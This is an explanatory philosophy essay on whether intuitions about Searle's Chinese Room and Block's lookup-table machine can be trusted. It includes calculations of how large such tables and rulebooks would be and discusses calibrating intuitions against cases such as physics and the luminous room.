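# Can intuitions formed on familiar cases be trusted for enormous lookup-table and rulebook thought experiments?

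## What do these thought experiments ask us to judge?

Suppose that a book of 10^1000 pages enables a person who knows no Chinese to answer any message in perfect written Chinese. Does anything here understand the language? Most people who hear a case like this immediately say no, without deriving the answer from a theory of understanding. Philosophers call such a judgement an intuition, and for more than forty years they have used this one as evidence about whether a machine could have a mind just by running a program. The question is whether the intuition is good evidence, given that everyone who has it learned to recognise understanding in people and other mammals, and has never seen a book of that size.

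Long before computers existed, philosophers imagined enlarging a mechanism to look inside it. Gottfried Leibniz, in a passage of the *Monadology* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill. A visitor who walked in would find parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. In 1978 Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as neurons firing in a brain, and asked whether the nation as a whole could be in pain.

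### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, moved the question from experience to language. He argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but people readily infer that he didn't, and Schank's program could give the same answer by using a stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

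As a test, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks like meaningless squiggles to him. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules are purely formal, so he can apply them by looking only at the shapes of the symbols. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which. The people outside call the first batch a script (background knowledge about restaurants), the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. He doesn't know any of these names. With practice, he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

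Searle also describes a comparison case, which retellings tend to drop. The same people pass him stories and questions in English, and he answers those too, because he understands them. His English and Chinese answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English ones. Searle concludes that following a program cannot be enough for understanding, since he has followed the program and understands nothing of the Chinese stories.

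The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the core of Searle's argument in three steps. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. The premise about Searle is about as secure as a premise about an imaginary case can be, since he is well placed to say whether a Chinese sentence means anything to him. The phrase "any system running it" is less clear, because Searle might be the system or only a part of it.

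The most common response to the Chinese room argument is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But he is one part of a system that also includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper and "data banks" of Chinese symbols, and they ascribe the understanding to the whole system, just as we ascribe knowledge of Chinese to a speaker rather than to a single region of the speaker's brain.

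Searle answered the claim that the whole system understands Chinese by imagining that the man memorises the ledger and the data banks, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man. Searle argued that he still understands no Chinese, so the system doesn't either. Searle felt embarrassed to give even this answer because he found it so implausible that a "conjunction of that person and bits of paper" might understand what the person did not. He also objected that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach might qualify, since it can also be described as processing information.

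Searle's memorisation answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, and critics have attacked that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block both argued that a man who had memorised the program would resemble a case of multiple personality, with two speakers in one head who know nothing of each other. Cole pointed out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will express the memories and opinions that the programmers wrote into the program, not the man's own height or breakfast. So if anyone understands the questions, it is not the man, and his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about whether the other speaker understands them.

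Searle had considered a version of this. He replied that the supposed Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. That describes the subsystem as the man experiences it, which is the description his critics reject. Their argument seems stronger here, because a person can fail to understand something that a process within him handles well. The memorisation answer therefore does not show that no understanding is present, though its failure does not show that some is. That leaves only the judgement that nothing in the room, or in the head, understands.

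### The table machine

Block's own conversational case had a narrower purpose. He designed it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge converses by typing and tries to tell a machine from a person. According to the definition, a thing has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being smarter than others. The definition sets no condition on how the thing produces its responses. To refute it, Block needed one example of a thing that has this capacity but no intelligence.

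To build his lookup table, Block starts with every string of sentences that a typist could type within an hour. There are finitely many, because only so many letters can be typed in that time. He keeps the strings that read as a conversation in which one party, who contributes every even-numbered sentence, always replies reasonably. (Nonsense is a reasonable reply to a request for nonsense.) He imagines a large and clever team doing this sorting on a very large grant. To make the replies convincing, the team might write them all in the character of one person with a definite history, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

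The machine that uses the list is very simple. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up. Block also describes a variant in which the conversations form a branching tree. The programmers prepare one reply to each opening remark the judge might make, then one reply to each remark that might follow, and so on. This avoids storing the same beginnings repeatedly.

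Both variants are lookup tables, or "table machines", which store a ready-made output for every possible input. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott works out what the entries would have to look like. In his example, the judge opens by remarking on the sunshine and, after the machine replies, admits that this was a lie. The table has an entry for those two remarks in that order, and its stored reply is a joke about having passed the first part of the test. The same admission after a different opening needs its own entry. The table must also record how long to wait before typing each character, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide than to add, and a judge would notice if she didn't.

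Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun and wrote it down. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible remarks without any intelligence of its own. The person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question first, though, while the programmers finished their work before the judge sat down. Block infers that the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a doctrine he calls psychologism. His verdict does not depend on the intelligence having come from the programmers. In a footnote, he says that a table created by cosmic accident, with no authors, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

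McDermott rejects Block's argument but grants that almost everyone who hears it accepts its conclusion. He traces the basic idea to a passing remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence. He disagrees only about why, attributing the lack to the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

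### Rules and stored answers

Searle's rulebook and Block's table could produce identical conversations, but the rulebook contains instructions for working out a reply, while the table contains only replies. The man in Searle's example follows the instructions using scratch paper, on which he can keep intermediate results and notes on what came before. If the judge asks, an hour in, what the two of them were discussing at the start, the man can consult his notes. The table machine has no such notes, so it needs a separate stored answer for every conversation in which the question might come up.

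The lookup table needs an astronomical number of pages because each further remark multiplies the number of possible conversations, and every conversation needs its own entries. A rulebook's length depends instead on how briefly someone can state the method, and Searle's description doesn't imply a book too large to fit in the universe. Schank's program, which Searle used as his model, ran on an ordinary 1970s computer, although it could discuss little beyond restaurants.

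Searle intends his conclusion to cover every program, and a lookup table is a peculiar kind of program, so he would certainly say that the table understands nothing. But someone who judges that a table of ready-made answers understands nothing has not yet judged a system that calculates its answers. Block separates the two cases. He invented a lookup-table machine that he judged to have the intelligence of a toaster, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he was also one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle. In a note to his paper, Block says he thinks some symbol-manipulating systems run by a little man inside are intelligent, provided that the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours.

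The Chinese book of 10^1000 pages therefore combines Searle's man and language with the contents of Block's table. This combination is common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, retelling an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland, describes Searle working with "his pad of paper and lookup table", although Searle's paper speaks of rules and calculations. In *building the chinese room*, the blogger segyges first constructs Searle's book as a list of every possible string of characters and finds that it would use up the atoms of a great many universes. The post then turns to a smaller book, which is possible because Chinese text is far from random and is much closer to what Searle described.

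Confusing a gigantic lookup table with Searle's rulebook affects arguments on both sides. A reader who feels sure that the table understands nothing may take this as support for Searle's thesis about programs in general. A critic may think that the Chinese Room fails because no such table could exist. A commenter on *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese Rooms "can't actually be built in real life" because their energy use would grow out of control, an objection that does not apply to a rulebook of manageable length. The essay itself is more careful, treating an operator who has memorised lookup tables as an easy case but noting that this does not defeat Searle's memorisation reply, since she might calculate her answers instead. These are single examples, and nobody seems to have counted how many readers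 confuse the two, but the confusion occurs in reference works as well as in comment threads.

### Intuition, understanding and consciousness

An intuition here is a judgement about a case that seems true at once, without being inferred from a stated theory. It need not be a feeling or a guess, and it can be correct. Searle reports one when he calls it "quite obvious" that he understands none of the Chinese stories. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in response to the Chinese Room (New Statesman, 2024), and critics have charged ever since that the whole argument rests on such a judgement. Block, warier than Searle, warned against appealing to an intuition without examining its source, and tried to trace the intuition about his own machine to the extreme simplicity of its processing.

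Few people dispute that the man in the Chinese room would not learn Chinese by shuffling symbols, and we could test something like this by giving a volunteer a small rulebook. But the argument depends on a further, contested intuition that nothing else in the set-up understands Chinese either, and no volunteer can report on that.

Searle declines to define understanding fully and works from clear cases. He understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese, while his car and his adding machine understand nothing. He agrees with critics that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, but says this is beside the point because the computer's understanding, unlike his partial understanding of German, is "zero". On his account, someone who understands has mental states that are about something, a feature philosophers call intentionality. For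 example, anyone who understands the word "hamburger" has thoughts about hamburgers. Block uses the word "intelligence" for thought or reason in general. A system might conceivably reason in some way without grasping what Chinese words stand for, so a judgment about its intelligence or its understanding does not automatically settle the other.

A further question is whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences, such as feeling pain or having red look some way to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that running a program might create understanding without consciousness, and that a sophisticated robot might be about as conscious as a dog while understanding no language. Searle came to tie understanding and consciousness closely together. By 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as a demonstration about "consciousness or intentionality", and the Internet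 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he identifies intrinsic intentionality, the kind that does not depend on an outside interpreter, with conscious intentionality. That is a substantial thesis about the mind, and the 1980 argument does not directly support it. Someone who finds it incredible that a book and a man with a pencil could jointly feel pain may well be right, but would still have to judge separately whether the pair can understand a question about hamburgers.

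## How large would the table or the rulebook be?

The size of a lookup table depends on how many different symbols the judge can choose from (V) and how many symbols long the conversation can be (n). The judge has V choices for each symbol, whatever came before it, so there are V^n possible strings. If the table stores an answer for each string, it has V^n entries.

These numbers are easier to compare as powers of ten. V^n equals 10^(n × log10 V), where log10 V is the power of ten that equals V. For a vocabulary of 1,000 words, log10 V is 3, so each further word of conversation adds three zeros: 100 words need 10^300 entries and 200 words need 10^600. This is exponential growth, and it means that doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of entries. Doubling the vocabulary matters much less. With 2,000 words to choose from, a 100-word conversation needs about 10^330 entries.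 (The table also needs entries for the shorter strings that lead up to each full one. But there are only a thousandth as many 99-word strings as 100-word strings, so they hardly affect the total.)

### Published estimates

The formula reproduces the published estimates, although they assume quite different conversations. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) supposed that two speakers exchange twenty remarks of ten words each, using only the 850 words of Basic English. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) assumes a conversation of 100 words and a vocabulary of 10,000. McDermott and segyges both counted the possibilities for a single message. McDermott used a message of 500 characters typed on a 95-character keyboard, and segyges used one of 100 characters drawn from the 20,000 most common Chinese characters.

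The largest figure comes from the blogger julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, part of a dispute about consciousness in language models. The figure concerns Pythia-12B, a language model that reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores each of the 50,688 tokens in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

| Source | Symbols (V) | Length (n) | n × log10 V | Published figure |
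|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi | 10,000 words | 100 | 400.0 | 10^400 entries |
| segyges | 20,000 characters | 100 | 430.1 | 10^430 sequences |
| Yudkowsky | 850 words | 200 | 585.9 | 7.6 × 10^585 entries |
| McDermott | 95 characters | 500 | 988.9 | 7.3 × 10^988 strings |
| julianrdcosta | 50,688 tokens | 2,048 | 9,635.6 | 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes |

The last figure is in bytes, and each entry holds a score for every possible next token. At eight bytes a score, an entry takes about 400,000 bytes, which adds only 5.6 to the exponent. The model gives the same outputs as the table and takes about 40 gigabytes, or 4 × 10^10 bytes.

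A machine that keeps no notes needs entries for whole conversations, as Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér note in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015), so a table of single messages is too small for the thought experiment. A book that covers every sequence of two 100-character messages in Chinese needs 10^860 entries. For sequences of three it needs 10^1290, which is more than 10^1000 pages can hold.

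To make the table smaller, McDermott limited the judge to strings built mainly from the 10,000 most common words, with some room for invented names and punctuation. This cut the number of possible 500-character messages from 7.3 × 10^988 to about 3.3 × 10^367. He then allowed for an hour's test with about fifty exchanges, which means raising that number to the fiftieth power. He gives the result as about 10^17,500, though 50 times 367 is 18,350. The error doesn't affect his argument, since he only needs the table to be far too big for the universe.

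He also noticed that the table could be smaller. In the version of Block's machine that stores one reply to each remark, the judge's remarks so far determine what the machine has said, so the table need not list the machine's side separately. If Yudkowsky's twenty remarks alternate between the speakers, only the judge's ten multiply the possibilities, and the table shrinks from 10^586 entries to about 10^293, which is still far too large to build.

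Other details make the table larger again. A judge could type the same sentence slowly and then quickly, and ask which was which. McDermott sets this possibility aside because a table that recorded the judge's timing would grow much faster. If the table had to distinguish ten lengths of pause before each character, V would rise from 95 to 950, and the number of entries for one 500-character message would rise from about 10^989 to 10^1489.

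### What would 10^1000 pages cover?

The figure of 10^1000 pages seems to be a plausible round number rather than the result of a published calculation. McDermott's count for a single message comes closest to it. With one entry to a page, 10^1000 pages could cover every string of about 505 characters from his keyboard. For segyges's 20,000 Chinese characters, the limit is about 232 characters (1,000 divided by 4.301, the base-10 logarithm of 20,000). That is a couple of paragraphs, and it has to include everything the judge writes during the conversation.

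Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and the book could answer them all with a single default reply such as "What?". To estimate how many sensible strings remain, Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. This means that someone who knows the language and has read the text so far is on average about as uncertain of the next letter as of a coin toss. On that estimate, there are about 2^n sensible texts of n letters, out of 26^n possible strings.

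Setting 2^n equal to 10^1000 gives n = 1,000 ÷ 0.301, or about 3,300 letters. Shieber assumes five letters to a word and 200 words a minute, so the book would cover about 660 words, or a little over three minutes of talk. If the machine does half the talking and only the judge's words increase the number of entries, the conversation could last nearly seven minutes.

The estimate of one bit per letter is rough and probably understates the table's size. Shieber's later work cites an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character, at which the book would cover only about 1,900 letters. Shannon's figure also measures typical English, whereas a judge who suspects a machine has good reason to write something unusual. For a 500-character message, one bit per character gives about 10^150 possibilities, while McDermott's more permissive rules give 10^367. The number for a suspicious judge is presumably somewhere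 between these, or higher.

By any of these counts, a book of 10^1000 pages is much too small for Block's machine, which has to converse for an hour. At 200 words a minute, an hour of talk contains 12,000 words, or about 60,000 bits, so the table needs about 10^18,000 entries. If the judge speaks for only half the hour, it still needs about 10^9,000.

### How much could a physical table hold?

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each atom could hold one page, a book of 10^1000 pages would need 10^920 universes. Storing more pages in each atom would not make the book fit in one universe. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites a bound from cosmology of roughly 10^122 bits for any observable process. Even if each page contained only one bit, the book would exceed this bound by a factor of 10^878.

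Aaronson still finds the table useful despite its size. He supposes, very generously, that two people might exchange up to 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious. The table for such a conversation would have more than 10^(10^19) entries, but that number is finite, so some computer program, in the mathematical sense, could carry on the conversation. He needs only that conclusion, which holds whether or not the table would fit in the universe.

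We can also start from a fixed amount of storage and calculate how long a conversation the table could cover. Because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, the length covered grows only with the logarithm of the storage. In his 2007 paper, Shieber assumed that the universe could store 10^200 bits, a deliberate overestimate, and found that this would cover about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk.

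Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the calculation. His assumptions favour the table almost absurdly:

- The machine stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres on a side. His earlier paper explains that any attempt to store information at a finer scale would concentrate so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole.
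- The store fills a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light years.
- Each possible conversation takes up only one bit, which is too little to record an actual reply.
- Talk carries one bit per character at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second.

The store then holds about 5 × 10^183 bits, or roughly 2^610, so it covers conversations of up to 610 characters, or 36.6 seconds.

Nobody could hold a conversation with that machine, since light would take billions of years to cross it. Shieber therefore looked for the largest store in which a signal could travel from the centre to the edge and back before the conversation ended. Increasing the radius allows a longer conversation, but only logarithmically, while the travel time rises in direct proportion. The two match at a radius of 13.5 light-seconds, about 4 million kilometres, and a conversation of 26.9 seconds. The age of the universe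 no longer enters into the answer. His other cases vary the size and density of the store:

| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| Universe-sized, one bit per Planck volume, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, with time for one round trip by a signal | 26.9 seconds |
| Same density, with time for 100 round trips | 25.7 seconds |
| Same density, the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
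| Capacity limited by surface area, with time for one round trip | 18.0 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The surface-area case uses the holographic principle, a result from quantum gravity in which a region's surface area limits how much information it can contain. This limit is a better guide to real physics than one bit per Planck volume. The last case is closer to what an engineer might attempt, and it covers only about 94 characters.

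Errors in the physics change these limits very little. If the universe were ten times older, the universe-sized store would have a thousand times the volume but would cover only another 0.6 seconds. Shieber's calculation takes a metre to be 1.616 × 10^35 Planck lengths. The correct number is about 6.2 × 10^34, so the calculation overstates the density about eighteenfold, but correcting it would shorten the times by only about a quarter of a second. His earlier paper considers a universe that could hold 10^1200 bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more than he had allowed. The table would then cover about 4,000 characters, still less than five minutes of talk.

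The speed of the conversation makes more difference to the time limit. Shieber assumes a speaking rate, but people in a Turing Test type. The 26.9-second limit corresponds to about 450 characters, which would take more than two minutes to type at 40 words a minute. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarizes his result as a test of "no more than a few seconds", which describes something like the machine one mile in radius rather than the largest that physics allows. Even two minutes is far short of Block's hour, and Shieber argues that a limit so short is incompatible with the notion of a Turing Test.

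Block anticipated the objection that the table would take up too much space. He suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the machine's tapes could fit into a volume the size of a human head. Shieber replies that current physics rules this out, because the holographic limit on information storage applies however finely matter divides. If that is right, Block's table is physically impossible anywhere in our universe, though it remains logically possible because a finite list of conversations involves no contradiction.

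### How large would a rulebook be?

A rulebook can be much smaller than a table because one instruction can serve for many inputs. In McDermott's example, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and adds that he will ask about it later. Whatever the name, a rulebook needs only one instruction to write it down and another to copy it out. McDermott does not let the table machine use this shortcut. With enough such shortcuts the machine would be an ordinary program, and nobody has found a short list of them that would make the table manageable and still let the machine pass the test.

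A multiplication table for single-digit numbers has 100 entries, and one for ten-digit numbers has about 10^20. The schoolbook method for long multiplication fits on a page, however long the numbers are. The number of steps grows only as the square of the number of digits, as Aaronson notes, so multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes on the order of a hundred steps.

Choi concludes that any finite rulebook able to answer every arithmetic question in Chinese must calculate, because there are infinitely many such questions and a table would need an entry for each. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out Block's table, because a judge with an hour to type can name only finitely many numbers. Choi accepts that Block's challenge still appears to hold for conversations of limited length.

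Nobody knows how short a rulebook for ordinary conversation could be, and there may be no way to find out exactly. The length of the shortest description of something is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and segyges points out that no general method can compute it. Aaronson considers the pessimistic possibility that nothing does much better than the table, so that every program able to pass the Turing Test would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. He sees no compelling evidence for this, and thinks there would be little hope of proving it at present even if it were true. People converse for hours using about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, so something of that size can hold a long conversation. The pessimist has to maintain that no efficient program could imitate the way the brain does this.

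Suppose the man in the Chinese room has a printout of the language model Pythia-12B as his rulebook. The model has about 12 billion parameters, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds. At 500 numbers to a page, they would fill 24 million pages, or 48,000 volumes of 500 pages each. These figures are simple arithmetic from the model's size, not a published estimate. The instructions for combining the numbers would add comparatively little, since they are mostly repeated multiplication and addition.

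To process one token, the man has to use each parameter roughly once, multiplying it by another number and adding the result to a running total. That makes 24 billion steps. At one step a second, without breaks, he would need about 760 years per token. He must process the question as well as the answer, so a ten-token question with a ten-token answer would take him more than 14,000 years, even if he kept all his intermediate results and never repeated a calculation. The real time would be longer, because multiplying long decimals by hand takes more than a second and the estimate leaves out some smaller calculations, such as those that relate each token to the earlier ones.

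A rulebook good enough to pass for a native speaker might have to be much longer than this. julianrdcosta describes Pythia-12B as a fairly small model, and a model with a hundred times as many parameters would fill 2.4 billion pages. That program would still be compact in the relevant sense, because a physical machine could store it and run it in a feasible amount of time. A laptop can store Pythia's 40 gigabytes and do in moments what would take the man centuries.

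The printed model also stays at 24 million pages as the conversation grows, up to its limit of 2,048 tokens, although the man needs more scratch paper and time. In the equivalent table, each additional token multiplies the number of entries by 50,688.

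## Why might judgements learned from familiar minds fail here?

Arithmetic can tell us how many pages a book would need, but no similar calculation shows whether the book, or the man using it, or the two together understand Chinese. For that, most readers rely on intuition. The main objection to doing so is that nobody has ever tested this intuition on anything like a book of 10^1000 pages. The argument has four steps:

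1. A source of judgements deserves trust about a kind of case only if someone has checked its answers on cases of that kind, or if feedback from such cases has shaped it.
2. Feedback from people and other mammals shaped our ability to judge who understands.
3. Enormous lookup tables and hand-operated rulebooks lie far outside that range.
4. So our verdict that they understand nothing carries little weight.

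We get feedback on our judgements about familiar minds when we find out that we were wrong. Someone who wrongly assumes that a colleague has understood an instruction discovers the mistake when the job goes badly. Misjudging a lookup-table machine has never had consequences for anyone, so our judgements about such machines haven't been corrected in this way.

### Can we calibrate an intuition?

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Robert Cummins (1998) compared philosophers' use of intuitions with scientists' use of observations. Scientists build a theory to fit what they have observed, then use it to predict what they haven't, so their predictions depend partly on how good the observations were. But they can check the instruments they observe with. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether his telescope had created them. Cummins's answer was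 to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at something whose size, shape and distance were already known and seeing what distortions it introduced.

Cummins argued that nobody can check philosophical intuitions against an independent answer key. Irikefe explains in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* that, for Cummins, the key can't come from intuition or from experts whose own intuitions are untested, and it must go beyond the cases everyone already agrees on. Only a worked-out theory of the subject could supply such a key, but anyone who had that theory could apply it directly to the hard cases and would no longer need the intuition. For the Chinese Room, the key would be a list of systems known on independent grounds to understand or not to understand, including some that run on rulebooks or tables, and no such list exists.

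This standard is too strict, because ordinary eyesight would fail it. Irikefe points out that the specialist who tests your eyes has to read the chart too, with eyes that also need testing. Galileo's telescope would fail as well. In a passage Irikefe quotes, the philosopher Edouard Machery notes that Galileo could check the telescope against towers on Earth but not against lunar mountains, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this limitation.

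Trusting the telescope on the Moon therefore took an extra step, which *Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues, 2012) calls extrapolative calibration. It requires some cases where we know the instrument works, plus a theory that explains why it should work elsewhere. For example, a telescope's glass bends light from the Moon just as it bends light from a tower.

So the first premise needs an exception for judgements that we have good reason to extend beyond the tested cases. The question is then whether we know enough about how we recognise understanding to extend our verdicts from mammals to rulebooks. Weinberg and colleagues think we don't yet have a good way to calibrate philosophical intuitions, though they leave open that we may find one. Irikefe is more optimistic. He argues that we judge philosophers' examples with the same abilities we use in daily life,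 and that we can generally trust those abilities when an example has "mundane realism", meaning that it could easily happen in the world as it is now. He excludes fantastical examples, such as people who split in two, because they would require different laws of biology or physics.

A lookup table too large to fit in the universe is a bad test case by this criterion because it isn't mundane. A man spending 14,000 years working through a printed language model is hardly mundane either, although the same program running on a laptop is. So even someone who defends philosophical intuitions has reason to set aside the intuitive judgement about the table.

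Until recently, everyone who conversed well had a brain that worked out the replies, and no pile of paper could converse. Experience therefore supported two rules, that fluent speakers understand and that paper doesn't. These rules conflict in the Chinese Room, and because they had never conflicted before, experience gives us no basis for choosing which to give up.

Feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement even in familiar cases. Irikefe cites a survey in which researchers showed Americans photographs of two presidential inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Donald Trump's voters picked his half-empty one, compared with 3% of non-voters. This is good evidence against the view that contact with reality is enough to make a judgement reliable. But the calibration argument claims only that we have no reason to expect reliability without feedback or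 a substitute for it.

### Quantum physics, relativity and common sense

Physics provides the best-known examples of confident judgements that failed outside their usual range. Suppose a source fires electrons at a barrier with a narrow slit, and a screen behind the barrier records where they land. When the experimenter opens a second slit, some places that electrons can reach through either slit alone receive almost none, and the hits build up into alternating bands. This contradicts the common-sense judgement that, with every old route still open, no part of the screen can receive fewer electrons than before. Akira Tonomura and colleagues demonstrated with an equivalent apparatus in 1989 that the bands appear even when electrons arrive one at a time, so the electrons aren't getting in one another's way.

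Relativity contradicts the common-sense assumption that two perfect clocks that agree when they part will agree when they meet again, however they have travelled. In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks around the world on airliners and compared them with clocks on the ground. The clocks lost about 59 billionths of a second flying east and gained about 273 billionths flying west, close to the predictions of relativity. Nobody could notice such differences in ordinary life, so people never had reason to correct the assumption.

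In *The God Delusion* (2006), the biologist Richard Dawkins attributes such failures to evolution. Our brains evolved in what he calls Middle World, where the objects that mattered to survival were neither very large nor very small. Small things there are more likely to move than large ones, so we treat whatever looks large as a fixed background. When the Earth turns, we therefore see the sun and stars move while the mountains and trees stay still. In a lecture covered in the McGill Reporter's *Strange science in the middle world*, he said that we "never evolved to navigate in the world of atoms".

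The computer scientist Robert Damper applied this lesson to the Chinese Room in 2001, in a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He complained that a program able to pass the Turing Test in Chinese was science fiction, so any paradox about it could be resolved only by common sense, and he said quantum mechanics shows "how fallible this is". His complaint about science fiction is dated now that programs can converse at length, but his worry about common sense doesn't depend on it.

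Dawkins's analogy fits Block's table better than Searle's room. A book of 10^1000 pages is as far from human scale as anything in physics, but a man, a rulebook and some scratch paper all belong to Middle World. The unfamiliar part of the room is its arrangement, in which someone carries out by hand the steps that are supposed to produce another speaker's replies. If intuition fails there, it is probably because we have no experience of such arrangements, so Dawkins's point about size is only a parallel.

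Derman, in *what humans can do*, disputes Dawkins's account even for physics, where Dawkins had said that we can't cope with the scales of quantum physics and relativity. Derman replies that we cope very well, because everything reaches us through detectors with pointers of human size, and that people can develop "amazing intuition" about electrons. This is a fair correction to Dawkins, but it supports the calibration argument. Physicists could retrain their intuitions because they kept learning from experiments when they were wrong, whereas philosophers who think about the Chinese Room have no experiments to correct theirs.

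### The luminous room

The most famous physical analogy appeared in *Scientific American* in January 1990, in an exchange between Searle and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) based his case on syntax (the formal shapes and arrangements of symbols) and semantics (their meaning). In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) replied with an argument of the same form about light.

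| Searle on programs | The Churchlands' parallel |
|---|---|
| Programs are formal (syntactic). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Minds have contents (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Syntax alone is not enough for semantics. | Forces alone are not enough for luminance. |
| So programs are not enough for minds. | So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. |

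The conclusion about light is false, as James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 when he identified light with electromagnetic waves. But the Churchlands imagine a critic of the time defending the third line with a thought experiment. A man in a dark room pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous. Yet it is pitch-black, and the critic finds it inconceivable that moving forces around could ever produce light.

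Maxwell could answer that the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of 10^15 according to the Churchlands. Visible light oscillates roughly 5 × 10^14 times a second, while a hand might move the magnet back and forth once or twice a second. At one stroke a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, most of the distance to the Moon, whereas a wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The magnet's waves are also much too weak for the eye to detect. The critic could reply that frequency is irrelevant, since the room contains everything that Maxwell's theory treats as essential to light. Maxwell would then have to maintain that the room is full of a kind of light nobody can see, and his audience would laugh at him even though he was right.

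Judgements learned from familiar minds may fail here as a detector fails outside its range. Human eyes detect visible light well, but seeing nothing in a room is no evidence that it contains no radio waves. The Churchlands think we are in a similar position with the Chinese Room. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but deny that his intuition about it lets him know that symbol manipulation could never produce understanding.

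Searle rejected the Churchlands' analogy. The explanation of light, he wrote, is causal "right down to the ground", but symbols considered only as symbols have no physical powers. A 0 or a 1 might be a voltage, a mark on paper or anything else, and all it can do as a symbol is lead to the program's next step. Further research won't find hidden powers in 0s and 1s, he argued, because we already know everything relevant about them. If "syntax" means an abstract pattern, it causes nothing and so isn't like magnetism. If it means the physics of the machine running the program, the analogy works but doesn't support strong AI, which holds that the hardware makes no difference.

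Several philosophers have looked for a third option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett pointed out that a program on a shelf can't even add, and that only a running program causes anything. David Chalmers made the same point with a parody, which argues that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse the written recipe with the baking. A supporter of strong AI can therefore say that understanding comes from the pattern of causes and effects in a running machine, and that many different materials can have the same pattern. This seems to answer the dilemma, though it doesn't show that such a pattern is enough for understanding. That becomes a question about a physical process, as it was for light.

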